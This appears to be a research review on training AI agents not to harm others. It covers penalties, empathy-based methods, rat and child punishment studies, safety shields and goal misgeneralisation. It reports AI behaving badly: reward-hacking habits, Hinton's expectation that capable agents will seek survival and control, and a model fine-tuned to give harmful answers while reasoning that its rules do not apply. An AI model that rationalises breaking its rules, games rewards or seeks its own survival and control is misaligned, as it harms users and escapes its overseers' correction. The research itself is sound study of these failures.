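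In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) then combined several ethical principles in agents called PriENE. A PriENE agent receives its ordinary reward plus the mean of three signals, which indicate whether its action improved total welfare, the position of the worst-off agent and equality within the group. Agents could gather only berries of their own colour, and some colours were scarcer than others.

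| Agents' principle | Berries, poorest agent | Berries, whole group | Inequality (0 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 |
| Total welfare | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 0.42 |
| Equality | 3.23 | 65.82 | 0.38 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 0.37 |

Training on total welfare left the poorest agent slightly worse off than selfishness did. Maximin is meant to help the poorest agent but hardly did, and the PriENE agents did better on this measure. Woodgate and Ajmeri do not explain why. Perhaps the maximin signal gives an agent little to learn from, because it is zero whenever an action affects only agents who are not the worst-off. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that rewarding each agent for following a principle does not guarantee that the group will achieve the principle's aim.

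### When the other party is unlike the agent

All these ways of combining losses assume that the agent has the right figures. If it estimates other people's losses from its own, it will be most wrong about those who differ most from it, and vulnerable people often differ from others in what hurts them. The robot that vacuums for Anna and Ben does not breathe, so if it imagined itself in Ben's place, it would not count the dust as a loss.

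Alamdari and colleagues examined this problem in two of their kitchen scenarios. They compared a robot that used the next cook's own value function with one that assumed the next cook would be like itself, an approach they adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks. In one scenario, the robot had contaminated the kitchen with peanuts and the next cook was allergic to them. In the other, the robot was tall and the next cook was shorter.

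| Scenario | Robot assumes the next cook is like itself | Robot uses the next cook's own value function |
|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Wipes the kitchen; the next cook cannot cook | Disinfects the kitchen; the next cook can cook |
| Salt | Puts the salt on the top shelf; the next cook needs an extra step | Puts the salt within reach; no extra step |

Disinfecting took one more step than wiping. A larger caring coefficient can correct a penalty that is too small, but it would not have made the projecting robot take the extra step. The robot saw no benefit in that step, and multiplying zero by a larger coefficient still gives zero.

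Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a robot may gain a reward by plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat. They suggest projecting only the kinds of loss that many beings share, such as physical damage, and leaving out rewards specific to a task or an agent. They also mention the "silver rule", under which the agent projects only its negative rewards. That would stop the robot from trying to plug in the cat, but the robot would still not learn about allergies. Their more promising proposals are to infer what the other party wants and to let it signal when it has suffered a large loss. A signal could teach the robot that peanuts harm some people, but only after someone had been harmed, and only if that person could send it.

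Even where projection gives roughly the right answer, it may not lead to a rescue. Tong and colleagues, whose agents smashed vats to free trapped people, also tested the method of Bussmann and colleagues. That method rescued people when the vat was close to the agent's shortest route, but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. The agent designed by Tong and colleagues instead estimates how well it could pursue a range of randomly chosen goals from the other's position. Its experience of being stuck in a vat lowers all those estimates, so it does not need to know what the trapped person wants. This works for losses that would spoil almost any plan, such as being trapped, provided the agent can suffer them too.

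Mohamed and colleagues ran the newest test of projection. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and applied the same model to what it saw others do. This worked well when all agents valued the same things. In one game, an agent had to pull a lever, losing a point, so that others could leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary agents never learned to pull it, but some that used projection reached the best possible total.

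Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Projection still left the poorest agent better off than access to everyone's true rewards did. But this is little evidence about projection's errors, because even agents that saw the true rewards did not act on the difference. The agents also all still liked apples, so they differed less seriously than an allergic person differs from other people. Mohamed and colleagues say their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events, and suggest that an agent could start from its own values and correct them by watching others.

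### Learning what hurts someone else

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to supply that correction, but many sets of rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the smallest Pac-Man game, Senadeera and colleagues' method inferred that the ghost lost 290 points when harmed, but also 257 when it took an ordinary step. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) reports a worse error in a later game where two agents could harm each other. The sympathy method did not infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent, and the agent trained with it harmed the other about as often as a selfish agent would.

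EMOTE combines inference with projection. If one agent likes green pellets and another likes red ones, the first can understand the second by imagining the red pellets as green. A neural network learns to redraw the other agent's situation so that the learning agent, using its own Q function, would choose the action the other agent chose. Training also penalises the network for changing more of the situation than it needs to. The learning agent then uses the same Q function to value the redrawn situation. In both games where agents could harm each other, EMOTE inferred that being harmed brought a large loss, and its agents did less harm than the earlier sympathetic ones.

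This approach needs something in the agent's own experience that resembles the other party's loss. A robot cannot have an allergy, but if it often saw someone avoid peanuts, it might learn to treat them as it treats water near its circuits. Senadeera and colleagues' method also needs a separate network for each party, which would be hard to provide in a crowd. In a related approach, *Artificial Empathy (2026)* tries to infer another agent's policy by observing the environment the two agents share, and aims to later combine that policy with the agent's own.

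Knowing what hurts someone does not give an agent a reason to avoid it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge from concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The agents weighted their partner's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. When λ was zero, learning to predict the partner did not produce cooperation. In a single round against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. But an agent with λ that high also scores better by cooperating against a defector, so a selfish partner can exploit it round after round. The simulations showed the same weakness when only one agent gave weight to the other's payoff.

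Inferring losses from behaviour is hardest when the other party is helpless. A baby who cannot crawl away from a hot radiator makes no choice that would reveal the pain. For such cases, a designer can return to Alamdari and colleagues' list of possible value functions and include people the robot has never met. Suppose the next cook would lose 50 points if an allergy kept them from cooking in a kitchen that hadn't been disinfected, and disinfecting takes the robot one extra step. If one cook in ten has an allergy, the average version of F makes disinfecting worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of 5 points. If one in a hundred has an allergy, disinfecting prevents an average loss of only 0.5 points, so the robot just wipes the kitchen. The worst-case version makes the robot disinfect however rare the allergy is, but only if the designer has thought to put an allergic cook on the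 list.

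## Do people and animals learn to protect others through punishment?

Most people grow up able to live among weaker people without hurting them. Punishment may be one reason, since parents punish children for hitting and courts punish adults for more serious harm. But most children also dislike hearing someone else cry, which the robots in the earlier examples do not. Punishment and an existing aversion can produce the same restraint, so the human case alone doesn't show that penalties could teach it to an AI system. Some experiments help to separate the two causes.

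### Sparing a stranger from electric shocks

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), adults learned which choices caused pain. On each trial, a participant chose one of two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own coloured zone, but on 30% of trials it led to the other picture's zone. There the participant made a second choice, which determined whether an electric shock was due. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others they were for a stranger. At the end, the participant and the stranger each received a tenth of the shocks they were due.

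The unusual trials show how a person learns. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and the stranger gets a shock there. Someone who thinks about the structure of the task will choose A again because it usually avoids the yellow zone, while someone who learns by habit will drop A because pain followed it. Psychologists call the first way of learning model-based and the second model-free. The robot on the fifteen squares is a model-free learner because it only keeps a running estimate for each action.

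Lockwood and colleagues treated each participant as a mixture of the two:

value of a choice = ω × planned value + (1 − ω) × habitual value.

Across 36 people and 9,792 choices, ω averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for the participant and 0.45 when they were for a stranger, mostly because participants abandoned a choice more readily after it had hurt the stranger. They were no less careful for the stranger, since the total number of shocks did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, planning had no advantage in this task, as simulated agents that only planned collected about as many shocks as agents that relied only on habit. The experiment therefore cannot show how much harm relying on habit would do in a situation where planning matters.

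Participants felt no pain when the stranger was shocked, yet they learned from it. The shock must have acted as a penalty because of a motive they already had, either concern for the stranger or a wish not to look callous in front of the researchers.

### What a rat will give up

Rats have less reason than people to worry about their reputation. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers put a second rat in the next compartment and made each press of the preferred lever also shock that rat through the floor. They then counted how many rats moved away from their preferred lever by more than chance would explain.

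| Condition | Rats that switched |
|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cagemate | 9 of 24 |
| Same, but the victim is a stranger | 2 of 12 |
| Same, but the rat has never been shocked itself | 2 of 14 |
| Cagemate gets shocks unrelated to the lever | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 1 of 14 |
| Harmful lever pays 2 pellets, the other pays 1 | 3 of 7 |
| Harmful lever pays 3 pellets, the other pays 1 | 0 of 11 |

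The nine switchers in the main condition cut their use of the harmful lever by 25% to 80%. Some rats gave up one pellet per press to spare their neighbour, but none gave up two. The groups were small, so the exact limit is uncertain, but enough extra food seems to have outweighed the rats' aversion, as enough reward can outweigh the finite penalties in the driving examples.

Several other details match what the simulated agents did. The rats learned nothing about the levers when shocks came at random, regardless of their choices, even though the victims showed similar distress. Six of the 24 rats sometimes pressed neither lever, which spared the victim completely but left the rat without food. One of them did this on 32 of its 60 free choices. Rats that had practised for about 480 extra trials, until they strongly preferred one lever, did not, as a group, switch to the other lever.

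Experience of pain mattered too. Nearly all the rats in the study had received four shocks themselves beforehand, and the group that had received none showed no significant change. This resembles empathic deep Q-learning, in which an agent judges another's position by how well it would expect to do there itself. Even so, most of the shocked rats kept using the harmful lever. Their neighbour's distress did not move them enough to switch, though they were able to change their habits. They moved to the other lever as readily as the switchers did when it began to deliver three pellets.

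Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, said they did not know whether the rats that switched had a selfish or an altruistic motive. A rat may stop pressing because it dislikes the squeaking, much as passengers dislike a crying baby on a plane. A rat with that motive would be just as content if the victim suffered out of earshot.

Some animals actively help others as well as refraining from harming them. *Why help others*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which rats could open one container to free a trapped cagemate and another to get food. Most freed the cagemate first. Prairie voles opened a door for a companion soaking in water, but were less inclined to open it when the companion was dry. In both cases, the animals acted to end distress they had not caused, as an agent under an outcome penalty would.

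In a later version of the lever experiment, rats had to give up more to avoid shocking another rat. They chose between a lever that gave them food and shocked the other rat, and a lever that did neither. According to the review *Exploring rodent prosociality*, females tended to deliver more shocks for food than males did, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

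When the rats learned to avoid pressing the harmful lever, the penalty was the other rat's distress, since nobody punished them for pressing it. A designer who trains a robot by subtracting points has to supply the aversion to others' distress that these rats already had.

### Mild threats and severe ones

Punishment from outside can also have a lasting effect, though a larger punishment does not always have a larger effect. In 1963, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith asked 22 nursery-school children, aged about four, to rate several toys. They then forbade the children to play with one of the toys, using either a mild or a severe threat, and later asked for new ratings. According to BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, none of the children played with the forbidden toy under either threat. After the mild threat, however, they liked the toy less than they had at the start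 and significantly less than they did after the severe threat.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own wishes without a good reason. A severe threat gives a child enough reason to leave a toy alone. A child who gives up the toy after a mild threat lacks such a reason, and may ease the discomfort by deciding that the toy was not much fun.

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested how long the effect lasts. Several weeks after children had resisted a very attractive toy, he gave them a second chance to play with it, and the threat no longer applied. Those who had received only the mild threat were more likely to leave it alone.

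A large replication has since cast doubt on the theory behind these results. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) repeated another classic experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more than people who feel they have no choice, but there was no significant difference. Writing the essay did shift opinions compared with writing on a neutral subject. The replication did not involve children, toys or threats, so it weakens the explanation of these results more than the results themselves. Still, the sample of 22 children was small, and *When Replication Fails*, the researchers' reply to commentaries on the project, describes studies with too few participants as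 a pervasive problem in this field.

A robot that learns from running estimates would do the opposite. Suppose it keeps one estimate for the straight route through the child's square and one for the detour, and each time it tries a route, it moves that route's estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual return. The designer removes the penalty once the robot has fully learned it. The straight route then looks better than the detour again after three trials if the penalty was 2, and after 47 if it was 200. The larger penalty restrains the robot for longer because the robot has no need to justify its past behaviour to itself.

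The children were also not protecting anyone, since playing with the toy would have hurt nobody. *It Is a Threat, But Is It Dissonance* discusses a study closer to ordinary morality, in which students came across lost money. At a military college with a strict honour code, students were very hesitant to pick it up in public but willing to in private. At a college with a more lenient code, students were likely to pick it up in either setting. The commentary rejects the original researchers' view that dissonance explains the pattern. The military college students still behaved as if the code mattered mainly when someone could see them.

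### A fine that made parents later

In the best-known field experiment on small penalties, parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine.

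| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned something from the fine. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the centre announced a fine, they had reason to think that it would do nothing worse. Removing the fine did not restore that uncertainty. Another possibility is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that paying relieved their guilt.

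The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whose criticism Econlib quotes, used the study as an example of an appealing result that his colleagues had accepted too easily. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with some changes he had suggested and reported the results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Late pick-ups rose again in the six centres with the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. But when researchers later described the day-care story in online surveys, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late. Their answers are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour, but they are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have worked.

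An agent that finds the best policy for its training signal can't respond as these parents did. Let R be a policy's expected task reward and H the expected number of penalised events. Suppose policy π is best when each event costs λ, and π′ is best when it costs a larger amount λ′. Then

R(π) − λH(π) ≥ R(π′) − λH(π′),

R(π′) − λ′H(π′) ≥ R(π) − λ′H(π).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves

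(λ′ − λ) × (H(π) − H(π′)) ≥ 0,

so H(π′) is never larger than H(π). Raising the penalty may fail to reduce the harm, but it cannot increase it. The proof assumes that nothing else changes with the penalty, and in Haifa something else probably did. The parents already had a reason to be on time, and the fine seems to have weakened it. A robot trained from nothing has no such reason to lose. A language model trained on human writing might have some equivalent, in which case a badly chosen penalty could do damage that the proof rules out for the robot, but the day-care studies cannot settle that.

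### Artificial mothers

If people owe much of their restraint to aversions they already have, a designer might try to build such aversions into an agent instead of penalizing it. Geoffrey Hinton proposed something similar at a conference in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and doubts that people could dominate them. He wants AI systems to have "maternal instincts" because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. According to Entrepreneur, he said he did not know how to do this technically.

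Hinton developed the comparison in Tenerife in October 2026. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his argument that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does, because she responds by instinct. She might prefer to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct, since she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton hopes that an AI system able to rewrite its own code would keep its concern for people for the same reason.

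The baby's cry acts as an outcome penalty, which the mother can end by feeding the baby or by closing the bedroom door. Hinton's proposal therefore depends on her caring about the baby and not just about the noise.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) turns this into a requirement for neural networks. Crossing the boundary set by care must never be worthwhile, however valuable the machine's own goals become. A fixed finite penalty can't guarantee this if the possible task reward has no upper limit. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) also draws on upbringing, but objects to adding values as a correction after a model has learned from its data. It proposes presenting the data in a chosen order, as first-person experience, with values included from the start. The paper only sketches this approach and offers no tested method.

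The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026) writes in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that, on this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

The rats offer some support for the biological part of this argument. When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in responding to another's pain, rats no longer avoided the harmful lever. This shows that rats need that region to avoid harming others, but a different mechanism might do the same job in a machine, just as aircraft fly without feathers. Thagard's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a machine would feel concern. A machine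 without feelings might still protect people reliably, but its designers could not infer this from the comparison with mothers and would need other evidence.

Others doubt the comparison itself. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré cites research finding that many mothers bond with their babies over time, and notes that Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers. If care is partly learned, it is more plausible that training could produce something like it, though the kind of training needed is still unknown. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Mothers decide a lot for a three-year-old, including when to keep the child indoors. An AI system that treated adults the same way might keep them safe much as the robot at the pond did when it locked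 the child in the shed.

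## Must someone be harmed before the agent learns, and does the lesson last?

Rats and mothers may have an aversion to another's distress. An agent without that aversion learns only from the penalties it receives, so harm has to happen in training before the agent can learn to avoid it.

Suppose the robot on the fifteen squares has already learned that the straight route is worth 7.29 and the detour 5.90 before a child first sits down in the middle square. The penalty is 2, and each trial again moves the estimate for a route a tenth of the way towards the actual return. The robot drives into the child 14 times before the detour looks better. With a penalty of 200, it does so once. A larger penalty reduces the number of collisions, but there is always at least one.

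Designers usually let the collisions happen in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. But the agent then learns only about the kinds of harm somebody programmed into the simulator. For example, a robot trained in a simulated kitchen where nobody has allergies won't learn that peanuts can be dangerous to some people.

### Blocking the harmful action

Another way to spare the victims is a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the dangerous ones. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes one that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For every available action, it calculates the probability of an accident within those steps, assuming that the agent chooses as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks any action whose probability exceeds a threshold. If that would block every action, it allows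 only the safest.

On the fifteen squares, a shield would keep the robot out of the child's square from the first day. But the robot would then never receive the penalty, so its estimate for the straight route would stay at 7.29. If someone switched off the shield, the robot would take that route and hit the child.

Könighofer and colleagues found something similar in a computer game in which two snakes race to eat apples of their own colour and die if they crash. The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with one. Two of those three also lost 100 points each time the shield blocked an action, so that they could learn what was dangerous without doing it. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

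| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, blocked actions penalised | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, blocked actions penalised | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents earned more reward during training, but after the shield was removed, the agent that had crashed in training avoided crashes best. Penalizing shielded agents for blocked actions helped, but they still didn't avoid crashes as well as that agent. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that such a penalty is harder to learn from because it falls on actions that might lead to a crash later, rather than on the crash itself.

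They conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep it in use. Two later papers support this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots trained for a competitive game, says it is critical to use the same filter in both phases, because the robot learns tactics that rarely trigger it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) instead suggests lifting the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The snake results are a reason to test such an agent carefully before letting it act without the shield.

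An agent trained without a shield may also fail to learn to act safely. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent in a grid with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

A shield also needs information about what is dangerous. Most designs assume that the designer already knows how the relevant part of the world behaves, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is seldom true. Their shield estimates the relevant probabilities from samples and plans for the worst case consistent with them. It has to be very restrictive when there are few samples, and it can permit more as the number grows.

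Most shields enforce restraint, but in principle they can also enforce a rescue. Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding can handle duties with a deadline. If a robot must pull someone out of the river within a minute, the shield could block every other action once time runs short. The robot would still need to know how to carry out the rescue.

### Learning from people who have already died

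An agent can learn from hospital records of patients who died, without causing new deaths. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of these, 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the records showed the patient's condition and which of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs the doctors gave.

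Records of this kind rarely contain enough variety to show which treatment is best. They may still show that some treatments usually end badly, so Fatemi and colleagues set out to learn which treatments to avoid. Their main signal is penalty-only: −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. If Q(s, a) is the best return available after giving treatment a in state s, then

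−Q(s, a) = lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a.

When this probability is 1 for every treatment, the patient is in a "dead-end", where death will follow whatever the doctors do. For all other states, the method limits how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a).

If at least 80% of such patients would die after a treatment, even with the best care from then on, the agent may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. This is an outcome penalty, so when a patient dies, the agent loses the same point whether it withheld treatment or gave the wrong drug.

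Fatemi and colleagues trained a second network with a reward of +1 for each recovery and raised a red flag when both networks' estimates were bad. Among patients whose records were not used in training, red flags marked more than 12% of the treatments given to those who died, measured 24 hours before death, with false alarms in 0.6% of cases. The estimates began to fall 4 to 8 hours before a patient's first flag. At that point, according to the networks' estimates, safer treatments than the ones the doctors chose were still available.

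Nobody knows whether those treatments would have saved anyone. Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, which can make an aggressive treatment look deadly, and Fatemi and colleagues leave causal analysis to later work. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to check its warnings. They also insist that nobody should stop treating a patient because of a warning.

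The approach needs a recorded death for each kind of danger the agent learns about, so it suits medicine, where the records already exist, better than a new kind of robot that can hurt people in ways no one has yet seen.

### Forgetting what no longer happens

Once an agent has learned to avoid harm, it stops seeing examples of harm. The lesson still lasts if the agent keeps its estimates in a table, because an entry stays the same until the agent tries that action again. But most modern agents use a neural network, and each update to the network can change the estimates for many situations at once. As harmful events become rarer in the agent's recent experience, fewer updates correct the estimates for them, so those estimates can become inaccurate.

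*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple game. A player on a hill earns more the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stop in time. With further training, it drifted into always climbing, fell off and learned to stop again, and it kept repeating this cycle. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to remember that it shouldn't.

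A bigger penalty does not help, because the agent forgets the large penalty along with the event. Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that learns only to recognise danger. It works as follows:

- After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer.
- The fear network trains on equal numbers from both buffers and outputs F(s), the probability that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe.
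- The main network learns from the ordinary reward minus a penalty for fear. Leaving out discounting, its target is r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where λ sets the strength of the fear.

The danger buffer never discards anything, so half of the fear network's examples are dangerous even if the last catastrophe was a million steps ago. On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the main network catastrophes more often, without a separate fear network, did not help.

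Results depended on how many states were stored before each catastrophe. In a second game, an agent balanced a pole on a cart. When the fear network had learned to recognise only the last five moves before the pole fell, its warning came too late to prevent the fall. The method worked much better with twenty. On the Atari games *Seaquest*, *Asteroids* and *Freeway*, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary ones, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agent may have found a way to trade lives for points, as an agent can whenever the penalty is finite.

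They also prove a limit on how much fear can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger, the loss is at most λε. On the hill, λ was 40, so if the best policy spent 1% of its time in danger, fear might lower the average reward by up to 0.4 points per step. Above 2.5%, the limit exceeds the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing. This is acceptable for a robot that should keep away from people, but a robot lifeguard has to go where someone is about to drown. If some rescues fail, the moments before each drowning enter the danger buffer, and the robot may learn to fear the water's edge.

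### New tasks and old rules

An agent can also forget a safety rule because its job changes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm on a series of household tasks with a coffee mug nearby. Every task penalised tipping the mug. Trained with an established method for keeping penalties under a cap, the arm completed 85% of the tasks, but it began tipping the mug much more often when it moved from a tap to a button, and again when the button task was repeated.

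Coursey and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining a penalty with a method that protects the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. The arm no longer had a burst of accidents at each change, but it completed only 14% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues' smoothed adjustable weight had the lowest average cost of all but completed only 1%. Costs varied enormously between runs, but no method combined a high success rate with few accidents. *SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee by calculating a region of network settings in which the old safe behaviour provably continues, and confining later training to it. So far this works only in small worlds where a program can list every state that matters for safety.

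The same difficulty arises with language models, because developers train them in several stages. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used no penalties and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 invented reports that presented animal welfare as part of good judgement. The model scored 77% on questions about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions, though that model saw far less text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

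Whether the lesson lasts may depend on the subject of later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a similar model, which initially scored 60.2% on 30 questions in English. It scored 35.7% after training on general helpfulness and 65.2% after the same amount of training on programming. The score after programming was not significantly different from the initial score. Helpful conversation and compassion may use the same parts of the network, so that changing one disturbs the other. The test is small and was graded by another language model, but the drop after helpfulness training is too large to be chance.

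### The coin at the end of the level

Even an agent that remembers everything may have learned the wrong lesson. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

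Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The reward was correct, but in training, getting the coin and going right always led to the same place, so the agent could earn the reward by pursuing either goal. In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

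The same can happen with penalties. If the child on the fifteen squares always sits in the middle, the robot may learn to avoid the middle square rather than the child. If the child then moves to the top row, the robot may run over the child on its detour around the middle. If every victim in training is a standing child, the penalty fits "don't hit children", "don't hit people" and "don't hit anything upright" equally well. A robot that has learned the last rule will avoid lamp posts but not a baby lying on the floor.

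More varied training helps, sometimes even when the added variety is small. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

But a few unusual cases are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A second task needed a similar share of unusual cases, and a third task needed only about 1%.

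Their explanation applies directly to victims who rarely appear in training. Suppose a person in a wheelchair is in the robot's path in one training run out of a hundred, and the penalty for hitting anyone is 2 points. A robot that avoids only people on foot loses 2 points in that run, or an average of 0.02 per run. Training may end with this policy because its average score is so close to the best possible.

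Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore had a second program choose the training levels, picking those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This would keep bringing back the wheelchair user until the robot learned to stop. In the corner maze, the approach worked when only 1% of the original levels were unusual. It worked less well when the program estimated the best possible score poorly. If a kind of level never came up, the program could choose it only if it could also create it. So if a designer forgot to include wheelchairs, the program would have to be able to add them.

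For language models, narrow penalties can have narrow effects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties for bad habits as they are found during training. A model trained for clinical counselling began to open its replies with "Okay", and without penalties the share of such replies rose from almost none to about 60%. With the new method, the habit grew just as fast until a penalty explicitly targeted it, even though penalties for other habits were already in force. Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw broader transfer from their documents about animals, which also made the model more compassionate towards people. The two studies used different models and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

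### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by first giving a model good character for later training to build on. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, published in November 2026, tested how well such character survives later training that rewards the opposite behavior.

The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can modify. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model did not have the last two preferences, so those rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. Three versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules, or none. The researchers trained the model first on invented documents about its constitution, then on sample answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which another model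 judged whether it followed the rules. Afterwards, it almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. It also gave fewer harmful answers when a harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem.

The researchers then rewarded harmful answers to the disguised requests while still penalising harmful answers to plain ones. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of disguised test requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same time, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model. The rate still reached 65% when the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to become harmful, so learning that rule did not cause the delay.

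In the original model, rewarding harmful answers also made them somewhat more common when a request was disguised as computer code, but barely increased them for plain requests or requests disguised as a story. The penalty on plain requests may have helped keep harmful answers to those requests rare, though the experiment did not include a version without it.

The character-trained models gave harmful answers even though they retained their rules. Before 92% of these answers, they wrote reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

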